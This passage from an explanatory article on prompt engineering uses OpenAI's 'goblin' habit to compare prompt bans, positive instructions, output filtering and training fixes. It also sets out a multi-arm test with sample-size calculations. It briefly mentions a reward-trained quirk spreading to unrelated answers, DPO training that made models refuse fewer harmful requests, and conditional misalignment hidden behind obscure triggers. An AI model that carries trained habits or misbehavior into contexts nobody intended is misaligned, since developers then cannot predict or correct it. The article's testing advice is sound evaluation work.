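OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks later training can spread such a habit further because developers reuse model-written answers. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the model had also learned to mention raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

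This was an overcorrection, not a boomerang effect. The reward was meant to make one personality more playful, but some of that playfulness also appeared in conversations where nobody had asked for it.

### A ban in the prompt or a repair in training?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tried the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company added a ban to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the ban, which appears twice in the prompt and forbids mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

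A ban in a prompt is quick to add and easy to remove, but it works only where the developer controls the prompt, and it leaves the habit in the model's weights. Fixing the habit in training can remove it everywhere, but this takes much longer and can cause new problems. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so filtering out every mention of a creature would have removed useful examples. Training can also backfire, as DPO did when it made models refuse fewer harmful requests. A developer may reasonably use a ban until the next model is ready, as OpenAI did, but both remedies need testing.

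OpenAI's account gives no goblin rates with and without the ban, so it doesn't show whether the ban worked or backfired. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* describes a long conversation in which ChatGPT, while discussing a presentation, kept mentioning goblins, including a "file-format goblin wearing a necktie". The writer half-seriously wonders whether OpenAI's changes to the prompt were to blame. One conversation isn't enough to tell, and the published ban was for Codex, not ChatGPT. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone with access to GPT-5.5 in Codex could compare goblin rates with and without it.

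### What the developers of models advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish advice on writing prompts, much of which favors positive, specific instructions over broad or emphatic bans. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling its Claude models what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown" (a way of marking headings, lists and bold text) with a request for flowing paragraphs. It also recommends giving a reason for a ban. A rule against ellipses should work better if the prompt explains that the answer will be read aloud by software that can't pronounce them.

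In its guide to Gemini 3, Google warns that a model may apply a broad ban such as "do not infer" too widely and fail at basic logic or arithmetic. Google suggests instead asking the model to calculate and reason from the supplied text without adding outside information.

Anthropic and OpenAI also advise limiting emphasis. Anthropic suggests replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", because the forceful version may make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, and recommends giving the model criteria for judgment calls, such as when to search. In Anthropic's example, the model obeys forceful wording too readily, which is the opposite of reactance.

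The companies don't always follow this advice. Anthropic's guide includes a sample prompt with the words "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". Google's guide to Gemini 3 includes one with the instruction "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests a prompt that bans the words "delve" and "leverage".

Google's guides give conflicting advice about where to put a ban. The guide to Gemini 3 recommends putting it at the end of a complex prompt, because the model may drop negative constraints that come too early. *Prompt design strategies*, which also covers Gemini 3, recommends putting essential constraints in the system prompt or at the very beginning of the user's prompt.

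None of these guides gives figures for the effect of negative or emphatic wording. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of removing rules. It reports that the company deleted more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For example, Anthropic replaced a ban on long comments in code with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

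This suggests newer models didn't need most of the old prompt. It doesn't show that bans are harmful, because Anthropic changed many things at once and says older models did need such rules. The companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. The word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues support preferring positive wording, though with exceptions.

The guides mostly warn about instructions that have a weak effect or go too far. None claims that banning a behavior makes it more common than it would be without the ban. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* comes closest to warning about reversals. It says that detailed instructions written for older models can make the new model's output worse, and it recommends that users consider removing them if the model does better without them.

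### Stating, banning or filtering

A developer who wants less of some behavior can describe the desired behavior, ban the unwanted one, or check the output with separate software.

| Method | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State the desired behavior | There is a clear alternative | The description may not rule out every unwanted case |
| Ban the unwanted behavior | The rule is narrow and has few exceptions | The prompt names the unwanted thing, and the model may ignore the ban or apply it too widely |
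| Filter the output | Software can recognize the unwanted output | It can miss paraphrases and block legitimate uses |

Stating the desired behavior is a good first choice because it avoids priming the model with the unwanted one. An earlier version of Google's *Prompt design strategies* claimed that examples also work better when they show a model a pattern to follow rather than one to avoid. The July 2026 version omits this claim, and neither version gives data.

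A narrow ban may be better when a rule is hard to state positively. For example, "Describe software bugs in literal terms" would discourage goblin metaphors but also useful ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's guide for ordinary users recommends one or two hard rules to block unwanted results instead of a script for every step.

Filtering cannot prime the model, because the forbidden word doesn't have to appear in the prompt. Anthropic recommends it for removing introductions such as "Here is..." that the model occasionally writes despite instructions. Software can also regenerate the answer whenever a forbidden word appears. If each attempt has a 10% chance of containing the word, the chance that two in a row contain it is 1%, and the chance for three is 0.1%. Regenerating won't help if the model nearly always uses the word when answering a particular request. A word filter would also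 have missed the stories that described a violin without naming it.

When a mistake could be serious, the developer should not rely on the prompt alone. Anthropic offers instructions that forbid an agent to send payments, but warns that this text "guides Claude and doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can request payments but none that can move money. The agent then could not send a payment even if it did the opposite of what it was told.

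### A test to run before deployment

Suppose a developer wants to add "Never mention goblins in your answers" to a coding assistant's prompt. A useful test compares several versions of the prompt, called arms, on the same requests.

| Sentence added to the prompt | What the arm is for |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the baseline for detecting a boomerang effect |
| "Write dates in the British format." | Shows the effect of adding any sentence of that length |
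| "Never mention goblins in your answers." | Tests the proposed ban |
| "Leave goblins out of everything you write." | Shows whether the result depends on the exact words |
| "Try to avoid mentioning goblins." | Tests a milder ban |
| "You must never mention goblins, under any circumstances." | Tests a stronger ban |
| "Describe software problems in literal terms." | Tests a positive alternative |

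If an irrelevant sentence raises goblin mentions as much as the ban does, the ban's content is probably not the cause. Testing several paraphrases of the ban is better than testing one, because a single wording may do unusually well or badly. If goblin mentions increase further as the ban gets stronger, that is firmer evidence of a backfire, though a reversal at only one strength can also be real.

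The requests should include some where goblins belong, such as debugging a fantasy game in which the player fights them. Otherwise, a ban that makes the assistant useless for that game could look like a complete success. The developer should score these requests separately, because a combined score could hide the harm.

The developer should choose the requests and the scoring rule before seeing any answers, and look at the results for each request as well as the average.

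The same design works for other interventions. For preference training, the baseline is the model before that training, and for a steering vector, it is the model with λ set to zero. Each method also has its own remedies, such as removing pairs of similar answers from the preference training data or removing the sharpest directions from the steering vector.

### How many answers are enough?

Rana could read a word's probability directly from an open model, but some commercial models don't allow this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the setting that returns token probabilities because the new models don't support it. Developers using these models have to estimate the probability by generating many answers and counting how often the word appears.

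The number needed depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose 10% of answers mention goblins without the ban, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 13%. A common standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power. This means the test will report a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and will detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent answers needed in each arm is approximately

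n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.13, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770 answers per arm. Comparing the ban with the baseline takes about 3,540 answers, and a test with all seven arms takes about 12,400.

| Rate without the ban | Rate with the ban | Answers needed per arm |
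|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 19,800 |

A test needs few answers to detect a large reversal, but many to detect a small one or one in a rare behavior. A ban may still do some harm even if the test finds no significant difference. For example, with 1,770 answers per arm and a measured rate of 10% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the ban's effect runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points.

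The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A developer could collect 1,800 answers per arm by sending 40 requests 45 times each or by sending 1,800 different requests once each. Repeating 40 requests gives useful results for each one, since roughly 30 answers per arm are enough to detect a rise from 10% to 40% on a single request, but it gives little information about other requests. Using 1,800 different requests gives a better estimate for ordinary use but almost no information about any one request. A developer who has the resources should do both.

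Testing many requests separately also produces false alarms. Even if the ban has no effect, about one request in 40 will show a significant rise by chance at the 5% level, so apparent reversals need a second test with fresh answers.

### Reversals that depend on context

Even a large test can miss a reversal that occurs only in certain contexts. Suppose an instruction raises an unwanted behavior from 10% to 50% in one setting and has no effect elsewhere. If that setting accounts for 2.5% of conversations, as Nerdy did, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. Detecting that increase would take about 14,700 answers per arm.

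Looking at the setting separately makes the problem much easier to find. A random sample of 1,770 conversations would include about 44 from that setting, more than enough to detect such a large rise. OpenAI found the source of the goblins after noticing how common they were among Nerdy users. But developers can only sort results by features they have recorded and thought to check. With conditional misalignment, the trigger can be as obscure as the format of an answer, so an ordinary test may contain no examples of it.

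An instruction's effect can also depend on the other instructions the model sees. OpenAI warns in *Using GPT-6* that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Developers should therefore test an instruction together with the files and other instructions the model will see in use.

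Test results from one model may not hold for the next. Anthropic says its sample instructions for reducing markdown can remove needed formatting from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less than earlier models. OpenAI likewise recommends reconsidering instructions such as "be concise" for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model is already more concise by default. Developers should rerun the test each time the model changes, including the arm without the instruction, to see whether the instruction still helps.

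Developers can also continue the test after release by leaving the instruction out of a small, random share of conversations. This covers contexts that nobody thought to include beforehand, and the random choice makes the comparison fair. Comparisons for safety rules should stay in a test environment, because leaving one out could harm users.
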